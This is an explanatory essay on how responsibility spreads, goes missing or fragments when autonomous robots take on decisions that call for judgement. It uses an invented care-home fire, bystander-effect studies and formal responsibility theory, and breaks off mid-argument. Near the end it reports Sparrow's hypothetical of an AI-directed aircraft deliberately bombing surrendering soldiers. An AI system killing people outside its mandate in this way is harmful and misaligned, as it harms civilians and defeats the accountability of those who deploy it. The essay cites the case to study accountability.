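# Diffusion of responsibility when autonomous robots make decisions that call for human judgement

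## Responsibility, robots and decisions that call for judgement

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less bound to act, or less answerable for a result, when others share the situation with them. Social psychologists coined the phrase in the 1960s to describe situations shared with other people. The same worry now arises with autonomous robots, machines that sense their surroundings and select and carry out physical actions without step-by-step human instruction. When such a robot makes or shares a decision that used to rest on a person's judgement, it can become unclear who answers for the result, and the people involved may feel that the decision was not fully theirs.

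### A fire in a care home

In an invented case, a fire breaks out in the kitchen of a care home at three in the morning. One nurse is on duty, and the home owns a robot that can lift people out of bed and carry them downstairs. A 91-year-old woman with a failing heart is in the room above the kitchen. Moving her might kill her, but so might the smoke if the fire doors give way before the fire brigade arrives.

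The home could have set the robot up in several ways. Under a veto arrangement, the robot goes to the woman's bed and starts moving her, and the nurse can stop it from a handset. Under an advice arrangement, the robot estimates the risks and recommends moving her or waiting, but acts only when the nurse gives an order. Under a solo arrangement, the robot decides what to do and does it, and the nurse has no control over it. The nurse has a say under both veto and advice, but they differ in what happens if she does nothing. If she is busy at the far end of the corridor, the woman ends up on the stairs under the veto arrangement and stays in bed under the advice arrangement.

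Part of the problem is arithmetic. Suppose moving her carries a 20 per cent chance of killing her and leaving her carries a 30 per cent chance (these figures, like the fire, are invented). If only her survival mattered, the robot should move her. But carrying her takes six minutes, in which the robot could bring out two other residents, each in less danger. She may also have told the staff last winter that she never wanted anyone to haul her out of bed again. And some people hold that killing her on the stairs is worse than leaving her to a fire that may not come, even if moving her gives her a better chance of survival. The decision calls for judgement because there is no agreed rule for how much weight each of these considerations should get, so someone has to weigh them and be ready to defend the choice.

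The legal philosopher Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives an example of such a defence. A driver who has hit your parked car may justify it by saying that he swerved to avoid a small boy who had run into the road, and that on the balance of reasons the boy mattered more than the car. If he had swerved to avoid a snail, you could accept his account of the facts and still reject the justification.

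If the manufacturer installs a rule such as "maximise the expected number of survivors", whoever chooses that rule makes the judgement in advance. That person gave the woman's own wishes a weight of zero, months before the fire and without having met her, and now has that choice to defend.

### Two senses of "autonomous"

Calling the solo robot "autonomous" can cause confusion because the word has two meanings. As Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum*, computer scientists call a system autonomous when it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers who follow Kant use autonomy to mean a rational agent's capacity to give itself moral law, that is, to act on principles it has reflectively endorsed. The solo robot is autonomous in the engineering sense, since it can complete an evacuation without a command. To be autonomous in the Kantian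 sense, it would have to be able to examine the principle by which it ranks residents and reject it if it could not endorse it. The nurse has this capacity, even if she doesn't use it in the middle of the night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes the same distinction and adds that philosophers still dispute which capacities make human beings free to act.

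Medsker and Virmani, who write mainly about software agents, insist on the difference for a practical reason. When an organisation blames a failure on its system's "autonomous behaviour", the explanation sounds complete but identifies nobody. They cite Air Canada, which argued before a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the airline was not responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice. The tribunal rejected the argument. In the care home, likewise, a manufacturer set the robot's objective and a manager picked the solo setting. Medsker and Virmani go further and hold that a system that appears to decide is always carrying out objectives and constraints that people chose. That claim seems too strong for a robot that has learned its behaviour from data. Its engineers chose the training but not everything the robot learned from it, and whether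 they must answer for all of it is an open question.

### Kinds of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible for her death?" can mean several different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility* sets out the four senses he distinguished: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. A slightly different list is more useful for decisions shared with robots.

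| Kind | Meaning | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | How much a party's own choices actually influenced the outcome | If the nurse would have ordered the move whatever the robot recommended, the recommendation had little influence on the death |
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a post | The nurse must look after the residents on her shift; the manager must see that the handset works |
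| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for what one did or failed to do | A manager who knew that the stop button stuck, and left it, deserves blame |
| Accountability | Having to explain a decision and face the consequences | Someone has to sit down with the woman's daughter and tell her why the robot moved her mother |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty | The company that owns the home may have to pay the family even if nobody on its staff did wrong |
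| Felt responsibility | A person's own sense that the outcome is his or hers | The nurse may lose sleep over a death she could not have prevented |

One of these often applies without the others. In an example from *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, a child running down a hall knocks a visitor into a Ming vase. The visitor's body broke the vase, but the visitor is not to blame. Less obviously, a person can be accountable without being to blame. If I damage your car, you may expect me to explain myself before you know whether I did anything wrong, and a good enough explanation clears me. Duff calls this stage answerability, and notes that in ordinary moral life we owe such answers even for pure accidents. So the nurse can owe the daughter an account of the night without having done anything to be ashamed of. Duff uses "liability" for openness to moral blame as well as to conviction, which is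 wider than the legal meaning in the table. Legal liability can exist without any blame. One offence covers anyone "found drunk in any highway", including a man whom police officers carried there.

The table omits Hart's capacity-responsibility because several of the entries require it. Duff describes the underlying idea as being someone whom others can legitimately hold responsible for anything at all. A robot can be a cause of the woman's death, but to deserve blame it would also need this capacity, which autonomy in the engineering sense does not provide.

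### When a person is to blame

Philosophers usually require both control and knowledge for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control, on which the agent could have done otherwise. The nurse has this control in the advice arrangement but not in the solo arrangement. The veto arrangement is harder to judge, because a working stop button is not enough to give her control. If the robot completes the lift in four seconds while she is steadying another resident on the stairs, she has no practical chance to press the button.

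The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that a person must, at least at first glance, be aware of to be blameworthy. She must know what she is doing. A nurse who presses "confirm" believing that she is silencing the alarm does not know this. She must also understand what makes the act wrong, or at least that it is wrong. She must foresee the consequence, though philosophers disagree over whether she has to foresee the specific harm or only that someone might be harmed. Finally, she must believe that she had an acceptable alternative. Carolina Sartorio disputes this last requirement, arguing that a person can be blameworthy even if she knows that she could not have done otherwise, provided that this knowledge plays no part in her deliberation.

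Ignorance excuses, but most philosophers make an exception when the ignorance is the person's own fault. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", such as throwing away the operating booklet unread. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that this leads to a regress. If blame requires awareness, the nurse is to blame for discarding the booklet only if she knew at the time that this was wrong and what it might lead to. If she did not, she is to blame only if that ignorance was also her fault, which raises the same question again. People rarely do wrong with that much awareness, so on this view far fewer people deserve blame than we suppose. Opponents cite a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. She was not thinking of the danger when she served the food, but she still seems blameworthy, so perhaps knowledge that she had but did not call to mind is enough. The care home case supports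 the opponents. Hardly anyone in a smoke-filled corridor consciously runs through the options, and a theory that excuses nearly everyone who panics or forgets probably requires too much awareness for blame.

Relying on a machine's advice also makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judges in several American states used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software produced them, in part because the algorithm was a trade secret. A nurse who reads "recommend move: 80 per cent" may understand no more about how the machine reached its recommendation.

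### Where "diffusion of responsibility" comes from

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in a New York street, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched without helping. Later research has questioned that account, but the report prompted Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, to ask whether the number of onlookers might itself explain why nobody helped. They suggested that people in a group might not help because the responsibility to help and the blame for not helping are both spread over everyone present, and because each onlooker can suppose that somebody else is already doing something.

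To test the idea, Darley and Latané put New York University students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, supposedly about the strains of college life. All the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had promised not to listen. On his second turn, one of the recorded speakers began to stammer, asked for help, choked, and said he was going to die. After about two minutes the sound cut out. Darley and Latané timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and ended the trial if the student hadn't done so within six minutes.

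Of the 13 students who believed that they alone could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut out. This fell to 62 per cent of the 26 students who believed one other person was listening, and 31 per cent of the 13 who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The students who stayed put were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, and Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping.

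The groups were small, but the difference was large, and later work found a difference in the same direction. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled data from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in dangerous situations.

A victim can still get help when many people are present. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the students' figures, this formula gives the man about an 85 per cent chance of getting help before the sound cuts out with one listener, 86 with two and 84 with five. But help came more slowly in the larger group, and after 45 seconds his chance of having been helped was about one half with one listener and zero with five. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues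 examined surveillance footage of 219 real public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

A fall in helping also does not prove by itself that anyone felt less responsible, although the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" suggests that they did. Darley and Latané recorded who left the room and when, and inferred the feeling from that. When they asked the students afterwards, those in the larger groups said that the presence of others had made no difference. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, get the same pattern from a model that includes fear of disapproval but not responsibility. Let *r* be the chance that any one person present will disapprove of the helper. With *N* such people, the chance that at least one disapproves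 is *s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. If embarrassment hurts *x* times as much as approval pleases, a person helps only when 1 − *s* − *sx* is above zero. With *r* = 0.15 and *x* = 2, that means *s* must be below one third. It is 0.28 with two people watching and 0.39 with three, so the person helps in front of two but not three. Ng and Clifton restrict the model to ambiguous situations without physical danger, and checked it against 42 studies.

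Psychological diffusion is the drop in a person's own sense of responsibility. Diffusion can also be structural, meaning that two or more parties could each have prevented the outcome, so responsibility does not fall on one of them alone. As far as the students knew, they were in both situations. A nurse with a veto could be in the structural situation and still feel as responsible as if she were alone.

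### When the other party is a machine

Darley and Latané warned that their experiment differed from a fire, where bystanders can see and influence one another. A situation involving a robot differs from their experiment in more ways than a fire does.

An intercom listener who thinks "somebody else must be doing something" is guessing, whereas a nurse who thinks this about an evacuation robot is relying on what the robot is for, and under the veto arrangement she can watch it act. Standing back may then be sensible until the robot picks the wrong resident. The robot's apparent competence could also make her more inclined to stand back. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they had identified someone more competent nearby. Darley and Latané saw no such effect when the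 other voice belonged to a premedical student who said he sometimes worked in emergency wards, but they tested this on only five people.

Embarrassment, however, should matter less with a robot, because a robot does not show disapproval. If Ng and Clifton are right that embarrassment is what holds bystanders back, a robot ought to inhibit people far less than a human colleague does. If the cause is shared responsibility, a robot could inhibit them just as much, as long as they expect it to act. The evidence so far concerns people's feeling of control over an outcome, not whether they help in emergencies. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that this feeling fell about as much beside a robot as beside a person, but did not fall beside an air pump that had the same influence on the task.

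The largest difference is where the responsibility goes. When five people hear someone having a seizure, each can hold the others to account, and one can take up the responsibility that another shrugs off. A robot cannot take up responsibility, so if the nurse lets the lift run because it feels like the robot's decision, her share does not pass to the robot. It may still be hers, it may belong to the people who built the robot and chose its settings, or, more troublingly, it may belong to nobody.

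## Diffused, missing and fragmented responsibility

Whether the nurse, the robot's makers or nobody is responsible for a harmful move depends partly on who could have prevented it. Several logicians and computer scientists have defined this idea precisely enough to apply it to any group of people and machines. They start from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have acted differently, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 in order to argue against it. They read "could have acted differently" strictly, so that a party has counterfactual responsibility for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

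### Factories, a governor and a hiring committee

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains the definition with two factories beside a river, where the fish die only if both factories dump their waste. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), 15 kilograms of the pollutant kills the fish, and responsibility for their deaths depends on how much each factory has in store.

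| Stock at A and B | What they do | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kg and 10 kg | Both dump | A and B, each without the other's help |
| 20 kg and 10 kg | Both dump | A only |
| 20 kg and 20 kg, choosing at the same time | One or both dump | Neither |
| 20 kg and 20 kg, A choosing first | A dumps | Neither |
| 20 kg and 20 kg, A choosing first | A holds back, B dumps | B only |

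With 10 kg each, there is structural diffusion, since either factory could have saved the fish. With 20 kg each and simultaneous choices, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. Neither factory can guarantee that the fish survive, since the other might dump. Even if only A dumps, and so kills the fish alone, A does not count as responsible, because B might have killed them too. That verdict is morally hard to accept, and it is an early sign that the definition is narrow.

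If the factories take turns, the gap shrinks, because B knows what A did and may find that the fish now depend on B alone. But taking turns does not always close the gap. In many American states, a death row prisoner can escape execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. If the board refuses and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent, neither is counterfactually responsible for the execution. The board could not have saved him by itself, because the governor might have refused, and the governor could not have saved him once the board had refused. If the governor went first, their roles would simply be swapped.

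The order of turns can also create diffusion. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men must send a woman and a man in matching costumes to an opening ceremony. Each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting one another and all three costumes differ, nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann dresses first and the men follow in turn, both men are responsible for the failure because each could have matched her, whereas only Ann is responsible if she dresses last.

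Responsibility is fragmented when different parties are responsible for different aspects of one outcome and nobody is responsible for the whole. Suppose under the solo arrangement the robot carries the woman down an unlit back staircase, where she dies. The supplier chose the route, a clerk forgot to record that she did not want to be moved, and the manager put only one nurse on the night shift. Each may be to blame for something, but none of them chose to move her. Diffusion differs in that each party is responsible for the same thing.

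In *Voids or Fragmentation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees use "fragmentation" more broadly, for any case in which the responsible people are not all responsible for the same features of the outcome. They also use a different test of responsibility, under which a person is responsible for a feature if his conduct helped to cause it and he had another option that was less likely to do so. In their example, a hiring committee splits its votes evenly between two voting theorists, Alice and Ben, and an econometrician, Charlie. The chairman breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to create the tie, and a vote for Charlie would have been less likely to bring in a voting theorist. She is therefore responsible for the hiring of a voting theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. The chairman is responsible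 for every feature, but under Braham and van Hees's broader usage this is still fragmentation.

### The problem of many hands

People often discuss these problems under the heading of "many hands", a phrase that the political theorist Dennis Thompson applied to government. Thompson (1980) argued that it is difficult to hold any one official morally responsible for a state's decisions because many officials contribute to them in many ways. The same difficulty arises with a robot, since designers, programmers, suppliers and managers all contribute to what it does.

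Diffusion, gaps and fragmentation are among the possible causes of the difficulty called many hands, but they can also occur without it. The clemency case, for example, has only two parties, and everyone knows exactly what each of them did. Conversely, forty engineers may have worked on a robot whose final release one director could have approved or blocked on her own. An inquiry might need months to work out who did what, but it would find neither diffusion nor a gap in responsibility for the release.

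Thompson does not think that people are excused because many others contributed. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one official, it excuses all the others too, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no other sufficient act been present. By that standard, both factories with 20 kg caused the death of the fish, so there is no responsibility gap between them. But Thompson finds that some harm remains unaccounted for under any test of causation. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, one can blame every individual who made a mistake and still find that the harm is far greater than all their faults combined.

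### Responsibility on a decision tree

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) represent arrangements as trees to find out which ones avoid diffusion. Each arrangement is written as (*Ag*, *Alt*, *T*, *act*, *ℓ*). *Ag* is the set of agents, and *Alt* is the set of possible outcomes, which has at least two members. *T* is a finite rooted tree that branches at every choice. For each branching point *v*, *act*(*v*) is the agent who chooses. For each end point, or leaf, *v*, *ℓ*(*v*) is the outcome reached.

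The central notion is the winning set. For an agent *a* and a set of outcomes *S*, winₐ(*S*) contains every point from which *a* can make sure that the process ends somewhere in *S*. One finds it by backward induction, starting at the leaves and working towards the root:

- A leaf belongs to winₐ(*S*) if its outcome is in *S*.
- A point where *a* chooses belongs if at least one of the points directly after it belongs.
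- A point where somebody else chooses belongs only if all of the points directly after it belong.

Now take a leaf *v*, and let *Anc*(*v*) be the points on the path from the root to *v*, including both ends. Agent *a* is responsible at *v* if

*Anc*(*v*) ∩ winₐ(*Alt* ∖ {*ℓ*(*v*)}) ≠ ∅.

An agent *a* is responsible at a leaf if, at some point on the way to that outcome, *a* could have ensured a different one. An arrangement allows diffusion if two or more agents are responsible at the same leaf.

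For example, if the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The President could have made it law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto.

Two more definitions lead to the theorems. An agent is a dictator at a point if, from there, he can secure any outcome he likes, that is, if the point belongs to winₐ({*Y*}) for every outcome *Y*. He is a dictator outright if this holds at the root. An arrangement is an elected dictatorship if every path from root to leaf passes through a point at which somebody is a dictator. Naumov and Tao prove two results:

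1. Any arrangement that does not allow diffusion is an elected dictatorship.
2. If it has only two agents, one of them is a dictator outright.

So two parties can avoid diffusion only if one of them can settle the decision alone, and a larger group can avoid it only by selecting, in effect, one member who settles it. Diffusion can still occur when one party has this power, as in the legislative example, where Congress is a "dictator" because it can kill a bill at the outset or pass it over a veto.

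Naumov and Tao begin the proof by merging successive choices by the same agent and removing choices that make no difference, which they show does not affect whether the tree allows diffusion. Suppose that in the simplified tree one official can either end the matter with outcome *X* or pass it on, and that a second official later makes the last choice. The second official has at least two outcomes to choose from, so at least one of them, *Y*, differs from *X*. If he picks *Y*, he is responsible because he could have picked something else, and the first official is responsible because she could have ended the matter with *X*. So in a tree without diffusion, nobody can end the matter early. Whoever makes the last choice must also be able to choose any outcome in the tree. If *Y* were missing from one branch, an earlier official could have prevented *Y* by steering the process into that branch,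 and would share responsibility with whoever chose *Y* elsewhere. Someone who makes the last choice and can choose any outcome is a dictator at that point, which gives the first theorem.

The second claim follows from a standard result in game theory, that one player can always force a win in a two-player game with turns, full information and no draws. With two agents, one can treat the process as such a game, which the first player to become a dictator wins. The player who can force a win could therefore have settled the decision from the start.

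Removing diffusion also removes gaps, because if every path passes through a dictator, then whatever the outcome, someone could have secured a different one. For decisions with two outcomes, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that when everyone knows all earlier choices, an arrangement is free of gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

The two theorems about diffusion assume that the agents take turns, that they know everything that has happened so far, and that nothing depends on chance. Without turns, a majority vote by paper ballot can avoid diffusion without a dictator. In a committee of three, it does so because no voter can guarantee the result, so nobody is responsible for it. Without full information, the definition of responsibility becomes unfair. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob draws the wrong one, he had a winning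 strategy, drawing the other straw, but he couldn't have known it.

Chance matters most in the care home. The woman may die whether or not the robot moves her, so nobody can guarantee that she lives. If her death were the outcome and chance an extra player, nobody would be responsible for it under any arrangement. The trees therefore show only who is responsible for moving her or leaving her where she is.

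### The three arrangements in the care home

Under the veto arrangement, the robot chooses first, and the nurse gets a turn only if the robot starts the lift. The root is *s*, the nurse's turn is *t*, and winᵣ and winₙ refer to the robot and the nurse. At *t* the nurse can secure either outcome, so *t* belongs to both winₙ({moved}) and winₙ({stays}). At *s* the robot can secure "stays" by doing nothing, but not "moved", because the nurse might stop the lift. The nurse can also secure "stays" from *s* by stopping any lift that begins, but not "moved", because the robot might never start one. The remaining arrangements are simpler, and the results are as follows.

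| Arrangement | What happens | Who is counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The robot starts and the nurse lets it run | Robot and nurse |
| Veto | The robot starts and the nurse stops it | Nurse |
| Veto | The robot never starts | Nobody |
| Advice | The nurse orders a move, or does not | Nurse |
| Solo | The robot moves her, or does not | Robot |

The veto arrangement thus has both faults. If the move turns out badly, there is diffusion. If the robot never starts and the woman dies in the smoke, there is a gap, for the same reason as in the clemency case: the robot is in the position of the board, and the nurse in that of the governor. (If the nurse could have carried the woman down herself, the tree would need another branch and the gap might close. Everything depends on drawing the options that people really had.)

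Other safeguards that require several people's consent follow the same pattern. To launch an American Minuteman II missile, the President must give the order and two officers, at locks 12 feet apart, must turn their keys at the same moment. Naumov and Tao point out that all three are responsible for a launch, since any of them could have prevented it. If the country is under nuclear attack and the President orders no retaliation, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because he could not have guaranteed that the officers would turn their keys. This diffusion is intended, since the rule exists so that several people can each prevent a launch. A stop button gives the woman in the care home similar protection. Jiang and Naumov regard diffusion as undesirable because it leads to a "circle of blame" and to the bystander effect. That is a claim about how people behave, so a theorem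 about trees cannot establish it. One would also have to weigh these effects against the value of a second chance to stop a mistake.

The gap is harder to defend. One way to close it is to add a second kind of responsibility. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), Shi calls an agent responsible for "seeing to" an outcome if the agent could guarantee it from the beginning, kept that power throughout, and made the choice that removed the last chance of a different outcome. The clemency board sees to the execution in this sense. Shi proves that with two agents, at least one is always responsible in one sense or the other, unless the outcome was inevitable. However, the robot is the responsible agent in the case of the woman it never tried to lift.

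Under the advice arrangement, responsibility is neither diffused nor missing. The nurse can secure either outcome whatever the robot recommends, so she is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense and she alone is responsible for what she orders. This holds even if she confirms every recommendation within half a second, because doing so doesn't change the tree. Her causal responsibility, meaning her actual influence on the outcome, might then be close to zero.

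The tree also has no gap under the solo arrangement, because the robot could always have chosen the other action. But Naumov and Tao note that writers use "responsibility gap" in two ways. It can mean that the structure of a decision leaves no single agent responsible, or that the agent who would normally be responsible lacks moral agency, as a small child does. If robots cannot bear responsibility, the solo arrangement has the second kind of gap whatever happens. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now the responsibility should probably pass to the robot's owners and manufacturers. There is a separate dispute, which cannot be settled by analysing the tree, about whether responsibility can pass to them when the robot has learned its behaviour from data.

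### A manager who chooses the decider

In an extended version of this case, a manager decides before the night shift whether the robot or the nurse will have sole control of evacuations. He cannot intervene afterwards. He picks the robot, and it makes a harmful move.

The robot could have left the woman in bed, so it is counterfactually responsible. The manager is not, because the nurse might have ordered the same move if he had picked her, so he had no strategy that guaranteed a different outcome. Yet he took the risk of leaving the decision to the robot, and if robots cannot bear responsibility, nobody is left to bear it. This is awkward for the theory because the manager selects one party and that party settles the decision, which is just what the first theorem requires of a group that wants to avoid diffusion.

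The result looks worse when compared with another of Naumov and Tao's examples, in which a dean can decide a question herself or refer it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. She is responsible whatever the committee decides, because she could have settled the question herself. The manager is not responsible, because he can only choose who decides. If he could also decide the question himself, he would be responsible too, so on this definition an official can avoid responsibility by giving up that power in advance.

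The definition can also pick out the wrong person. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion* describes a crash involving the uncle of one of its authors. He braked for a yellow light, as a careful new driver would, and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking, whereas the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. He is therefore the only one counterfactually responsible for the accident, which broke his neck. The two cases show that counterfactual responsibility measures the power to prevent an outcome. It does not identify who behaved badly or took an unreasonable risk, and by itself it is not enough for blame.

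Braham and van Hees's test handles the manager's case better than Naumov and Tao's because it compares probabilities instead of requiring guarantees. Suppose the robot makes a harmful move in 10 fires out of 100 and the nurse in 2. The manager contributed to the harm by picking the robot, and picking the nurse would have been less likely to contribute to harm, so he is responsible. If the figures were reversed, he would have picked the safer option and would not be responsible, which seems right. The test's weakness is that it depends on these probabilities, and Braham and van Hees leave open where they come from. A manager who believed the supplier's brochure might estimate them very differently from an engineer who had watched the robot on a staircase.

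A second remedy is to ask who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. For example, a conference reviewer who ignores a paper assigned to him is responsible for the missing review, but if the programme chair never assigned the paper to anyone, nobody is responsible for the missing review, and the chair is responsible for that gap. The idea extends to third and higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible for it at order *n* or lower.

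That guarantee counts robots among the agents. In the veto arrangement, the robot again has second-order responsibility for leaving the woman in bed, because by starting the lift it would have passed the decision, and the responsibility, to the nurse. Shi remarks that higher orders are most useful when some of those who affect the outcome, such as young children or autonomous machines, are not proper subjects of responsibility. If we exclude the robot, the manager is responsible for the gap, because he could have made sure that a human being was responsible whatever happened, either by giving the nurse sole control or by choosing the advice arrangement. This holds even if the robot was the safer choice. In that case it would be wrong to blame him for his decision, but it seems fair to ask him to explain it, since his arrangement left nobody else who could.

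Shi describes a case in Montana where something similar nearly happened. In 1984 a court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years in prison for murder. By 2014 the state's clemency board had made clear it would refuse his petition, while the governor supported it. Legislators then considered a bill that would let the governor decide alone. If they had rejected the bill and the board had refused the petition, nobody would have been responsible for keeping Beach in prison, either counterfactually or by seeing to it. The board's refusal would no longer have counted as settling the matter, because the legislature could have bypassed the board. But the legislature would have been responsible for this gap in responsibility, since passing the bill would have left the governor responsible for whatever he chose. The state House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted Beach clemency that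 November.

Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands also shifts attention from outcomes to the people who design organisations. He warns that the search for past designers may run into the same difficulty, because many people will have shaped an organisation over the years and some will have left. So he would name particular people in advance to monitor its structure and correct or report its defects. They need enough independence to criticise the organisation and enough inside knowledge to see what is wrong, and these two needs can conflict. In the care home, one person would be assigned to check who controls the robot on each shift, and would have to answer for the lapse if the setting left nobody in charge.

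### How hard it is to check an arrangement

With two or three parties, anyone can find the gaps and the diffusion by hand, but the work grows quickly as parties are added. If 30 people and machines each make one yes-or-no choice, there are more than a billion possible courses of events. Shi shows that a computer can check a fully written-out tree in time proportional to its size, but the tree for these 30 choices would be enormous.

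Jiang and Naumov therefore study arrangements described by a compact logical formula, in which each party acts once and in a fixed order. They prove that deciding whether such an arrangement is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question of the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that a given condition holds?" Deciding whether the arrangement is free of gaps is Π₃-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question of the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* such that, for every *z*, a given condition holds?" Computer scientists generally believe that no fast method can answer all questions of either type.

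Checking for both faults together is only Π₂-complete, and so apparently easier than checking for gaps alone. If there is no diffusion, then once some party can guarantee that no harm occurs, nobody who acts later has any influence left, so the checker does not need to search through the later choices. Higher orders of responsibility make checking harder. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* closes every gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each extra order adds two layers. These results concern the hardest cases, and many real arrangements will be easier to check, but an organisation with dozens of interacting staff and machines cannot count on finding a sound arrangement by testing one design after another.

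### The price of avoiding fragmentation

Braham and van Hees prove a theorem for decisions with at least three possible outcomes. If an arrangement never leaves any feature of an outcome without a responsible person, and never produces fragmentation in their broad sense, then it has a dictator. The care home case has at least three possible outcomes if the robot can also bring out two other residents before the woman. Unlike Naumov and Tao's two theorems about diffusion, this one does not require the parties to take turns. It implies only that, in an arrangement without a dictator, at least one possible course of events leads to a gap or to fragmentation, and that course may be very unlikely.

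Fragmentation invites argument about whose part was larger, and it can make people responsible for results they abhor. Braham and van Hees give the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which George W. Bush carried Florida and New Hampshire although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes there. Nader voters could have made a Bush victory less likely by voting for Gore. On this account, they are responsible for Bush's victory, while Gore voters are responsible only for Nader's defeat.

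Even so, Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps. They argue that a gap lets culpable managers escape responsibility, whereas people who know they will be responsible have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again. Their preference seems right for the care home too, though it does little for the dead woman's daughter. She may want one person to explain what happened on the back staircase, but may have to hear about the route from the supplier, the missing record from the clerk and the night shift from the manager.

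## Does a robot's autonomy leave nobody responsible?

A decision tree may show that the robot could have left the woman in bed, but her daughter cannot sensibly blame a robot, so she will turn to the people behind it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who deserves blame for what it does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the same argument against autonomous weapons, and much of the later writing on robots and responsibility replies to these two papers.

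### The argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, and an owner who runs it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Responsibility lies with whoever has control, and the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the owner.

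Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how difficult the ground was to cross, and avoids ground that looks difficult. It drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. A more mundane example is a bank of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. The designer has to permit some errors because the lifts learn by making them.

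A programmer's control diminishes by degrees from one kind of software to the next. If she writes every line of a program, she can inspect and correct it. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she may not know the order in which the rules apply, but she can still read them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so she can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning while in use, her test results go out of date. A care-home robot that kept learning from the home's own staircases would be among the systems she controls least.

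Sparrow imagines a crewless aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same for that reason would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who should be tried when no human pilot made the decision.

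He starts with the programmers. If they were negligent, they are to blame, but they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who knew the risk and launched it anyway is responsible for what it does, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and he would be punished for decisions he did not control. Sparrow thinks nobody can punish the machine. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people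 they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Put in general terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. A robot is not a moral agent, so it cannot deserve blame.
2. When a robot is autonomous enough, the people who make and use it can neither control nor foresee what it does.
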